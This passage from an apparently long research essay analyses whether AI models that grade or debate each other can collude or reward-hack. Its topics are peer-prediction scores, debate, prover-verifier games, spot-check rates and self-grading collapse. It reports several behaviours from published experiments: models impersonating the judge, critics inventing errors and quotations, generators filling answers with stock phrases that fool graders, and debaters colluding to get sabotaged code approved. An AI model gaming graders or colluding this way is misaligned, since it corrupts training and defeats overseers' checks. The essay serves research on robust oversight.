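The table compares the two scores in the essay game. Each column has its own scale. The prediction scores assume that the expert knows what both graders are doing, except in the fourth row, where the expert expects both to be honest.

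| What the two graders do | Average prediction score | Average determinant score |
|---|---|---|
| Both grade honestly | 0.066 | 0.0081 |
| Both always say "good" | 0 | 0 |
| Both swap "good" and "bad" | 0.066 | 0.0081 |
| Only one swaps them | −0.205 for the swapper | 0.0081 |
| Both grade by length | 0.693 | 0.0625 |

Under the determinant score, a grader's score does not fall if it swaps the labels "correct" and "incorrect" while the other grader does not. Kong designed the score to reward any consistent relationship, including one between people with opposite tastes. A swap makes both determinants negative, so their product stays positive. A simpler score that rewards agreement beyond chance would have penalised this grader. Chen and colleagues address the problem by starting the discriminators near truthful behaviour and keeping later updates close to that starting point. This restriction,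 rather than the score, prevents the discriminators from swapping the labels. Because the swapped labels form another equilibrium, their proof that the discriminators settle on a unique truthful equilibrium can apply only near that starting point.

A test of the method used three discriminators of about seven billion parameters each, without changing the models' weights. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the majority vote was right 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for the best alternative method. Much of the improvement came from the weaker discriminators. On a set of difficult science questions, one improved from 57 to 86 per cent, while the strongest improved only from 83 to 85. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, the majority vote scored 22.5 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

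### What two models can reveal about each other

Qiu and colleagues report that peer prediction often works with only two participants, one honest and one deceptive. The honest one scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on which models took part. Their theorem does not explain this difference. If the expert's probabilities are consistent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(t \mid s)}{P(t)} = \log\frac{P(s,t)}{P(s)\,P(t)} = \log\frac{P(s \mid t)}{P(s)}$$

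where $s$ and $t$ are the two answers. Each participant therefore earns the same score for predicting the other, whichever one is honest. Any difference has to come from something else, such as inconsistencies in the expert's estimates.

The determinant score also pays both members of a pair equally. Kong showed that it can rank graders by quality once there are at least three informative ones whose errors are independent. In the essay game, the average determinant for graders $i$ and $j$, after scaling for the number of essays, is

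$$D_{ij} = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)\,g(1-g)$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their accuracies and $g$ is the share of good essays. With two graders, the designer learns only the product. If half the essays are good, a value of 0.09 fits two graders who are each right 80 per cent of the time, but also one who is right 95 per cent of the time and another who is right 70 per cent. A third grader supplies two more products, which is enough to work out all three accuracies, apart from the possibility that everyone has swapped the labels.

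However, a third grader does not help if the first two rely on the same cue. Suppose the first two grade by length and the third grades honestly. The determinant is 0.25 for the first two and 0 for each pair that includes the honest grader, so the honest grader earns nothing. The two that grade by length are the majority, and a developer would need some trusted grades from outside the group to discover that they are wrong.

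## Does setting the models against each other prevent collusion?

Under peer prediction, two models can still both gain from a shared habit. Debate removes this common interest by having the models argue in front of a judge, so that whatever one gains, the other loses.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. A debate has four steps:

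1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
4. Training makes each model more likely to win.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about every possible destination, because the debate has narrowed to one point that is easy to check. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

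"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. A judge network that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing which pixels the judge would see. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. The players chose their pixels by computer search, and the judge's weights did not change during the debates.

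### Why going easy does not pay

Suppose Alice's solution contains an error. The judge passes the solution with probability 0.9 if Bob keeps quiet and 0.3 if Bob points out the error. The table uses these invented figures to compare debate with a rule that rewards both models when the judge passes the solution.

| What Bob does | Alice's reward in debate | Bob's reward in debate | Each model's reward if they share it |
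|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the error | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Keeps quiet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Silence triples the reward for both models when they share it, but in a debate it lowers Bob's reward by 0.6. No private convention can raise both rewards in a debate, because they add up to 1 whatever the models write. Taking turns to lose doesn't help either. If the models alternate between 0.9 and 0.1, each averages 0.5, and their combined reward is the same as if they had competed.

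This protection depends on three conditions. First, the judge must be independent of both Alice and Bob. If the judge were trained alongside Alice and rewarded for approving, the two could develop a convention at Bob's expense.

Each player must also be trained on its own reward. This matters in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where one set of weights plays both roles. Each update trains the model on a single turn, using the reward for that turn's player and treating the earlier turns as fixed text. If the update used the sum of the two rewards, every debate would earn the same total reward of 1, and the model would have nothing to learn from.

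Finally, the rewards must add up to a constant. Irving and colleagues warn against adding a bonus when both debaters are honest, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the pair could collect the bonus with lies that fit together. They also mention that a model could hack the debate software so that both players always win.

Even a slight common preference can be enough for competing models to collude. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses debaters that know which of two answers is right. They commit to an answer one after another, and if they all agree, the debate ends and the human has to accept their answer. Otherwise they present evidence, and the answer with more supporters wins. One randomly chosen supporter of the winning answer earns 1. Each debater also cares a little about whether the human ends up right.

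Three debaters that slightly prefer the human to be wrong will all give the wrong answer. If the first two split, the third decides the outcome and is equally likely to be rewarded for either answer, so it follows its slight preference and chooses the wrong one. The first two foresee this and also choose the wrong answer, which resembles tacit collusion. With two debaters, the result depends on the judge, because a split is a tie and goes to whichever answer is easier to support with evidence. If that is the wrong answer, both debaters give it even if they would slightly prefer the human to be right, so the failure is in the judging.

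### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The frozen judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out maths problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers had the correct answers but withheld them from training, except in one comparison run.

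When Alice trained without Bob, it learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became a less and less reliable guide to whether the answers were correct.

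With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. A gain of two points is small, and it rests on three runs without Bob, four with Bob and one on the correct answers. The steadier accuracy is more useful in practice to developers without labels. It came at a price in speed: the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

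Bob's behaviour is direct evidence that going easy on Alice stops being rewarded. The usual prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way whether the prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest possible attack. It sometimes found steps that Alice had skipped and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

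In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the facts. They discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer, so they accept misleading critiques as long as Alice learns to give correct solutions.

### When the critic fools the judge

Bob's critiques can mislead the judge badly enough to ruin the training. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of Bob's critiques, they grew much longer and Bob won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed, probably because correct solutions lost about as often as wrong ones, so Alice's reward depended little on whether her solution was correct. Limits of 50 to 150 words on the critique prevented the collapse, though they may keep Bob from explaining a subtle error.

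Bob's reward rose at Alice's expense, so this failure did not involve collusion. A colluding Bob would have held back criticism that could win. Making the players compete harder can break up a collusive pair, but it also gives them a stronger incentive to fool a judge that is easy to fool.

In a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, debate training made the solutions more accurate, but the critic again learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies, which did not train the debaters. One found that critiques improved accuracy, but that selecting the critiques most likely to win added little. The other found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

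Even a critic that can recognise wrong solutions may struggle to convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained their critic, Bob, on correct labels, it learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Debate also offers little protection against a mistake that the judge and both debaters share, since neither debater will point it out.

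Giving Alice a chance to reply can make up for some of the judge's weakness. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, the judge was least reliable with no critic, better with a critique, and best with a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was under the stronger judge without a rebuttal. The arguments were poor, with Bob inventing quotations and Alice replying in bold capitals.

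### Adding a sender that wants to deceive

A frozen judge can't learn a private code, but some receivers have to learn, such as the reader in a natural language autoencoder. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let the receiver learn but give the sender an incentive to deceive it. The receiver, called the verifier, earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The sender, called the prover, sees more than the verifier and earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes". Their incentives therefore align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

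In the simplest version, the prover receives a bit, 0 or 1, and sends one of 16 tokens to convince the verifier that the bit is 1. The prover can send the token "1" only if the bit is 1, so that token is proof. Most of the other tokens are available in either case. A fully cooperative pair could use token 7 for 1 and token 9 for 0 without making mistakes. But a prover that always tries to get a "yes" would send token 7 for both bits, so the verifier learns to ignore token 7 and rely only on the token "1".

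Anil and colleagues tested this by freezing each trained verifier and training a prover to deceive it. They ran a second game in which the prover gives the verifier a location in an image to check for a coloured plus sign.

| Test of the frozen verifier | Trained with a prover that always wants "yes" | Trained with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted, both games | 100% | 100% |
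| False claims rejected, token game | 100% | 0% |
| False claims rejected, image game | 99–100% | 0% |

(The tables in the paper label the second measure "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of 0. The captions call it specificity, which fits.)

The cooperative verifiers accepted every claim, true or false, once the sender turned hostile. Measuring accuracy within the pair would not have revealed this.

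The guarantee depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues proved that every equilibrium is complete and sound if the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the problem and the prover then responds. This means that some prover can establish every true claim and no prover can establish a false one. The proof assumes that the verifier is capable of a strategy that achieves this. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send nothing informative. If both choose at once, they can also get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover. The experiments used something close to simultaneous play, so the theorem did not guarantee their success.

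### Language models as helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to school maths with models from the GPT-4 family. One model played both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that a small verifier rated as convincing, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. In each round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, labelled by whether the final answer was correct, and then trained the provers against it.

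The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as before training, and more of them were correct. A model trained only for correct answers was correct even more often, but people found its solutions much harder to check.

At first, the helpful and sneaky solutions differed in style. Helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so the verifier could score well by recognising which prover wrote a solution, without checking the mathematics. A small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last. The main reward encouraged this change by penalising any solution the verifier scored below average, so the sneaky prover had to write like the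 helpful one. Under a reward that put each role's goal first, the styles stayed distinct, and the verifiers didn't become steadily harder to fool.

The relative size of the models also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, though Kirchner and colleagues say they may not have found the best settings for that case. Another possible explanation is that a similar prover can predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. If so, this training may also work poorly for two peers that grade each other.

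### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how much a hostile sender guarantees when none of the players is perfect. A network called Merlin picks a small part of an image to help a classifier called Arthur name the image's class. A third network, Morgana, picks a part to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them sent the part, and may answer "Don't know".

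Suppose Arthur has to tell boats from islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands, much like the selector that marked beer reviews with punctuation. Arthur would always be right, although neither part is evidence of the class. Morgana can break this code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then does better by answering "Don't know" whenever he sees only sea or sky, so Merlin has to show part of the boat.

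The guarantee concerns Merlin's precision. Take the part that Merlin chose from one picture, and find all the pictures that contain it. Precision is the average share of them that belong to the same class as the first. It is at least

$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is how often Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class, and $\epsilon_s$ is how often Morgana fools Arthur, each measured on the class where Arthur does worse. $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success at exploiting Merlin's features with Merlin's own, and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly a set of features can be spread between the classes.

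With the sea-and-sky code, Merlin never fails and Morgana always succeeds. If the other three quantities equal 1, the formula guarantees a precision of at least 0.5, which is the code's actual precision and no better than guessing. If Merlin's failure rate and Morgana's success rate are both 5 per cent, the guarantee rises to 0.90. With the same rates, it falls to about 0.61 if Morgana is only a tenth as effective as Merlin, because a weak attacker's failures are little evidence of high precision.

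It falls to 0.71 if $\kappa$ is 6 instead. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of fish and fruit. In one class, six pictures each show a different fruit, and in the other, a single picture shows all six. Each fruit appears once in each class, so seeing one doesn't help identify the class. Merlin can still use fruit as a code for the first class, and Morgana can exploit the code in only one picture of the second. The researchers can't currently measure $\kappa$ for a realistic dataset, and they assume it is small. The theorem also covers only two classes.

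A companion theorem drops $\kappa$ by leaving out the few pictures where the strategy fails. According to *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which extends the method, the theorem shows that if even the best Arthur and Morgana can almost never disagree with Merlin, then Merlin's features determine the class on almost all of the data.

Wäldchen and colleagues also tried to make Merlin cheat. They trained Arthur on census records to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for showing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled sex indirectly by showing "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the discrimination continued but was hidden. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, a moderate penalty led Merlin to reveal the person's sex again. A heavier penalty kept sex hidden, but accuracy fell to about chance.

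The researchers had first removed marital and family status from the records because both are strongly related to sex. When they left these fields in, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex. A hostile sender makes arbitrary codes unreliable, but it can't do this to a code based on a cue that correlates with the label in the data. All these methods also train the receiver on correct labels, which developers who use mutual grading often lack.

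### Arguments too complex to check

Debate can fail even when both players try their hardest to win. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard subclaims, one of which must be false. The opponent knows there is an error but can't find it, so the judge sees no flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this happened without prompting in earlier experiments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol that avoids the problem but requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check.

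Brown-Cohen and colleagues shift the burden of finding an error instead:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim.

Bob wins if neither player can find a flaw. For example, if Alice submits code with a bug that nobody can locate, Bob can give low probabilities to the claims that its parts work. Alice then has to show that one of those probabilities is unreasonable. The researchers proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with a comparable amount of computation.

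An honest Alice can also win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. A proof that needs all of its 100 independent steps to hold is unstable. If Bob gives each step a probability of 0.99, the chance that they all hold is only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The protocol may therefore reject correct but unstable arguments, though it does not accept false ones. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which three of the researchers found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

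### Models that already want to collude

These guarantees assume that each model tries to win. Two models that share another goal, such as getting sabotaged code approved, might accept a lower reward to achieve it. Bob could stay silent about the sabotage and lose the debate on purpose. Kenton and colleagues say that already misaligned models "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". They expect debate training to work because it begins with models that are not yet misaligned enough to do this. Training then "locally precludes collusion", they argue, because a model that starts to go easy on its opponent loses reward.

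One of their experiments comes close to testing a pair that begins by colluding. The researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers, and Bob to convince the judge that wrong answers were right and right answers wrong. With the weakened judge, training still brought Alice to about the same peak accuracy as debate with ordinary prompts, because Alice came to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were less reliable than with ordinary prompts.

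Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a prompt is probably easier to override than a goal that a model has learned. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes shows. If Bob never criticises the sabotaged code, training never rewards the criticism, even though it would have won the debate. The researchers therefore suggest training models through debate first, and only then using full debates to catch bad behaviour after deployment.

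## How much ground truth keeps two graders honest?

A spot check compares a randomly chosen grade with a trusted one, such as an expert's mark or the result of a software test. A few spot checks can be enough to give graders a higher reward for honest grading than for dishonest grading. The number needed depends mostly on how graders are rewarded for unchecked grades.

### Two ways to pay for unchecked grades

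In the essay game, an honest grader matches the trusted label 80 per cent of the time, and a grader who goes by length matches it 50 per cent. Suppose careful reading takes effort worth 0.03 per essay and judging length takes none. The designer checks each grade with probability $p$, and a checked grade scores 1 if it matches the trusted label and 0 if it doesn't.

Under Design A, every unchecked grade earns the same fixed amount. Nothing a grader reports can change that amount, so only the checks matter. Honest grading earns more when

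$$0.8p - 0.03 > 0.5p, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 0.10$$

Under Design B, an unchecked grade earns 1 if it matches the partner's grade. Two honest graders match on 68 per cent of essays, and two who grade by length always match. The pair earns more by being honest only when

$$0.3p > 0.32(1-p) + 0.03$$

which requires checking about 56 per cent of the essays. Even then, a pair that already grades by length may not change, because a grader who switches alone stops matching its partner on half the unchecked essays.

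| Share of essays to check so that... | Design A, fixed pay | Design B, pay for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest graders earn more than two who grade by length | 10% | 56% |
| One grader gains by leaving a pair that grades by length | 10% | 66% |
| One grader gains by staying honest with an honest partner | 10% | 0% |

The last row is the case for Design B. A grader with an honest partner loses at least 0.15 per essay by switching to grading by length, even without any checks. Rewarding agreement therefore helps keep an honest pair honest, but it makes a pair with a bad habit much harder to correct. It also doesn't stop an honest pair from gradually relying more on length.

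Subtracting the agreement expected by chance doesn't change the 56 per cent threshold, because it lowers the agreement score by 0.50 both for honest graders and for those who grade by length. Mistakes in the trusted labels raise both thresholds. If those labels are right only 90 per cent of the time, Design A requires checking 12.5 per cent of the essays instead of 10.

### Why paying for agreement can require more checks

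Gao and colleagues proved a general version of this result by comparing two check rates. The first is the lowest rate that makes honesty a grader's best choice, whatever the others do, when unchecked grades earn fixed pay. The second is the lowest rate that makes honesty the best equilibrium for every grader when a peer-prediction rule sets the pay for unchecked grades. The second rate is at least as high as the first if, with no checks and graders who don't mind effort, their best low-effort strategy is an equilibrium that pays them more than honesty. When graders can all see the same low-effort cue, this condition holds for every general-purpose peer-prediction rule that Gao and colleagues knew of.

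When graders get a fixed reward and are spot-checked, the incentive only has to be strong enough to get one grader to read carefully. Under peer prediction, careful reading must also earn graders more than the whole group could get by following a shared habit. Gao and colleagues add that a marking system with fixed rewards and spot checks worked well over three years in a large class.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that the result depends on how the model is set up. Gao and colleagues fix the reward for a checked grade, but a designer could raise it. If a correct checked grade earns 10 instead of 1, Design A requires checking only 1 per cent of the essays and Design B about 11 per cent. Gao and colleagues also add up pay item by item, whereas a designer could pay graders by rank.

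The third objection concerns the theorem's assumption that all lazy graders read the cue identically. The next table relaxes this assumption for Design B with the correction for chance. It assumes the cue is unrelated to quality and splits the essays evenly.

| How often two graders match when both use the cue | Share of essays to check |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0% |
| 68% (as often as honest graders) | 10% |
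| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 56% |

Design A needs to check 10 per cent of outputs in every row of the table. Peer prediction needs fewer checks than Design A if the graders agree less about the cue than about quality, and more if they agree more about the cue. The second case, shown at the bottom of the table, is more likely for two language models and a cue such as length.

### How many checks is a scoring rule worth?

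Xu and colleagues propose expressing the value of any scoring rule as a number of spot checks. The spot check equivalence of a rule is

$$\sup\{X : f(\text{rule}) \geq f(\text{spot checks on a share } X \text{ of the items})\}$$

where $f$ measures how well a scheme motivates effort. One choice for $f$ is how fast a worker's average score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. A rule with an equivalence of 0.4 motivates workers as well as checking 40 per cent of their items against ground truth.

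In one simulation, 50 workers labelled 500 items, with five workers on each item and pay by rank. When the workers made a moderately high effort, plain agreement did as well as checking more than 60 per cent of the items, and Correlated Agreement did as well as checking slightly less than 50 per cent. These percentages were much lower when everyone made little effort, because each worker's score then depended on other workers' noisy labels. The determinant score, which the discriminators in Peer Elicitation Games use, did poorly because it varied too much by chance.

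Peer prediction does far better in these figures than in the theorem, but a lazy worker in the simulation labels items at random, independently of the others, as in the first row of the table above. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that peer prediction replaces no spot checks under the theorem's condition, and that easily judged cues are common in practice. For example, people who label chatbot answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds far more easily than whether it is true.

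### What changes when the graders are models in training

A model doesn't get tired of reading, so the effort penalty of 0.03 has no direct counterpart in training. The nearest equivalent is how hard a grading method is to learn. A model might learn to grade by length within a few updates but need thousands to learn to find errors in proofs. It can therefore learn to rely on a cue such as length first, even if honest grading would eventually earn more reward. The 10 and 56 per cent thresholds show which design needs more checks, but they are not targets for a training run.

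Reinforcement learning reinforces answers that score above average, so a fixed reward gives it nothing to reinforce. Under Design A, a grading model would therefore learn only from the checked items, which is ordinary training on labelled examples. Raising the reward on checked items to make up for checking fewer of them keeps the average incentive the same, but each update then depends on a few large rewards and is noisier.

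The checks also have to cover the generator's current outputs, because a grader can do well on a stored set of old answers and still approve a trick that appeared in the latest batch. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows why records from the verifier cannot replace new labels. It studies a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, with a training record that contains every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient. Nothing in this record depends on which accepted answers are wrong, so a monitor that uses only the record will raise the alarm equally often whether there are many accepted errors or none.

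Moya and colleagues also proved that no adjustment based on this record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct answers. This worst-case result assumes that every accepted answer is equally open to doubt. A developer who reads the answers and notices that one is nonsense has added outside knowledge through an informal spot check.

Their analysis also gives a reason to start checking early. Let $a$ be the share of answers the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The log odds that an accepted answer is wrong change at the rate

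$$a(1-a)\left[d \cdot (v_C - v_R) + q\,|d|^2\right]$$

Each $v$ is the direction to move the weights to make a group of answers more likely: $v_E$ for accepted errors, $v_C$ for correct answers and $v_R$ for rejected answers. The difference $d = v_E - v_C$ points from correct answers towards accepted errors. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so, other things being equal, training pushes harder towards accepted errors when the verifier accepts more of them.

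Trusted labels for some of the accepted answers allow a targeted correction. In an experiment with a language model, correctness fell as the verifier's reward rose, and a correction based on such labels reversed the decline. The correction must outweigh the verifier's reward, and the theory does not cover a verifier that is also learning.

### Removing the anchor and putting some of it back

Rentschler and Roberts measured how much ground truth one self-grading model needed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems, using the log-probability of its own "Yes" verdict as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. When they continued training well past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

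Averaging the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The generator found phrases that most of the graders accepted. The researchers then showed the grader the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the grader saw answers to 10 per cent of them, and declined only slightly when it saw 1 per cent.

So little ground truth may have been enough for two reasons. The model began as an honest, if mediocre, grader, so the labels only had to keep it honest. The reward was also a log-probability, which has no lower limit. For a wrong solution, a grader that can see the right answer might give "Yes" a probability of 0.001, which makes the reward −6.9, while a fooled grader might give it 0.9, which makes the reward −0.1. A rare check with a large penalty can have as much influence as many ordinary ones, as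 it did when the checked grade earned 10.

The stock phrases also appeared across the whole dataset, so penalising them on a few problems discouraged them on the others. A trick that worked only on unchecked problems would not have been penalised. The result comes from one small model on easy problems, so 1 per cent may not be enough elsewhere. Having no labels is usually worse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting, and majority voting worked only for models specialised in maths.

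### How training runs mix checked and unchecked work

The simplest mixture rewards labelled and unlabelled problems differently. *TraPO* (2025) rewards correct answers on labelled problems and agreement among the model's own attempts on unlabelled ones. This resembles Design B, with the labelled problems as the checks. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Shen, Tu and Wang combined correct-answer rewards with a judge's score for the reasoning. They found that the correct-answer rewards stabilised the judge's score, and that the judge's score helped the model on related tasks.

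A developer can also check part of an answer against ground truth. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides each grading checklist into items that a program can compare with a known target, such as a time of day, and items that need a judge. The model can then earn undeserved credit only on the judged items.

For mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes supply the trusted label. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a vote among the model's attempts selects an answer, and a formal proof in the Lean language determines whether that answer earns the reward. Of the answers this check approved, 84.5 per cent were correct, compared with 75.9 per cent for a language-model judge. But the judge approved 96.1 per cent of the correct answers, while the Lean check approved 88.0 per cent. Accuracy rose steadily in training with the Lean check, while runs that rewarded the model's certainty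 collapsed. Lean checks formal statements exactly, so the check's mistakes presumably come from translating ordinary questions into formal ones.

Poor checks can do harm. *SAFE* (2026) reports that a verifier became less accurate when its training data included 5,300 extra examples that had failed a check against the evidence. In *TruthRL* (2025), replacing a language-model verifier with a simple rule led the model to decline most questions. The rule probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so declining was safer.

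A developer who can get only a few true labels may want to choose which problems to label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tries to select the problems where a true label would change the training update most. The size of that change depends on the label, so the method has to estimate it before the label is known. Estimates based on the model's own uncertainty could miss mistakes it makes with high confidence, which is a reason to keep choosing some problems at random.

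### Replacing human labels in stages

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a system that started with human labels for mathematical proofs and gradually needed fewer of them. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score came to theirs. A verifier could therefore receive full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if the flaws it listed did not exist.

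The researchers closed it with a second check. Experts rated the verifier's written criticisms, and a model called the meta-verifier learned to reproduce their ratings. The verifier's reward became

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

so the right score now earns little if the criticism behind it is invented. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier gave those ratings, and its feedback had also trained the verifier, so they are closer to a partner score than an independent one.

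The generator must also grade its own proof. Its reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the generator rates it worthless, but earns nothing if the generator rates it perfect. Because the verifier scores the proof, this rewards honesty only to the extent that the verifier's scores are accurate.

To label new proofs, the verifier examines each one several times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the reported flaws are real. A proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support, or a perfect score of 1 if no analysis finds a real flaw. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but a proof with a flaw that every analysis misses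 would still enter the training data with a perfect score.

In an independent test, experts judged that the finished model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computation per problem. This is good evidence that the pair had not drifted far from real mathematics, but it doesn't show how many human labels were necessary.

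*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends the idea to hard-to-verify tasks in general. The same network writes the answers and grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both skills together. The developers say this improves performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but in describing the method they don't say how many annotations they used or compare the results with training without them.

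### When nobody can check the work

When experts can judge work but programs can't, the experts' opinion can serve as the label. *Thomson* (2026) describes AI judges calibrated to the preferences of subject experts, with automatic checks wherever a task allows them. Some work has no trusted label at all, such as a proof too long for any expert to follow or a plan that takes decades to play out. For that work, a developer has to hope that honesty learned on checkable work carries over.

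The essay game shows how that could fail. Suppose 60 per cent of the items are maths problems, all of them checked, and the rest are essays that nobody can check. The overall check rate is above the 56 per cent that Design B needs, but graders can tell an essay from a maths problem. They can grade the maths honestly and the essays by length, and earn 1.00 per essay instead of 0.65. The theorem by Gao and colleagues assumes that each grader uses one strategy for every item, but a neural network can use different strategies for different items. The check rate therefore has to be high enough within each kind of work that graders can distinguish.

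A developer can train the model to grade its own latest answers to maths and coding problems, then have it grade essays, in the hope that its grading skill transfers. This training keeps its judgement of maths and code up to date as the generator changes. Because the same weights do all the grading, better habits in one subject may well spread to others, but so may bad ones.

The evidence on transfer is mixed even between checkable tasks, since a verifier that works on one benchmark can fail on another. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and were trained on a verifier's preferences. For one pairing of model and verifier, accuracy on new questions from a visual maths benchmark rose from 65 to 73 per cent. On MMMU, which covers many subjects, the same pairing gained 3.8 points on the questions it trained on but lost 0.8 on new ones. Six pairings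 on MMMU gained an average of 3.5 points on the training questions and lost an average of 1.4 on new ones.

Developers can test whether honesty carries over to unchecked work by holding back answers they already have. They could give a pair of graders correct labels only for maths, have the pair grade legal questions, and then compare those grades with the withheld legal answers. If the graders don't grade the legal questions honestly, there is little reason to expect honest grades on essays, which can't be checked this way. Even graders that pass the test might collude on essays, because essays may contain a cue that the legal questions lacked.

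## Do new learners and new partners break a private convention?

When nobody can supply labels, a developer can still change which models take part. A private convention forms when two models adapt to each other, so a model introduced later might not learn it. Whether replacing a model helps depends on what the new model learns easily and whether it already has the same tendencies as the old one.

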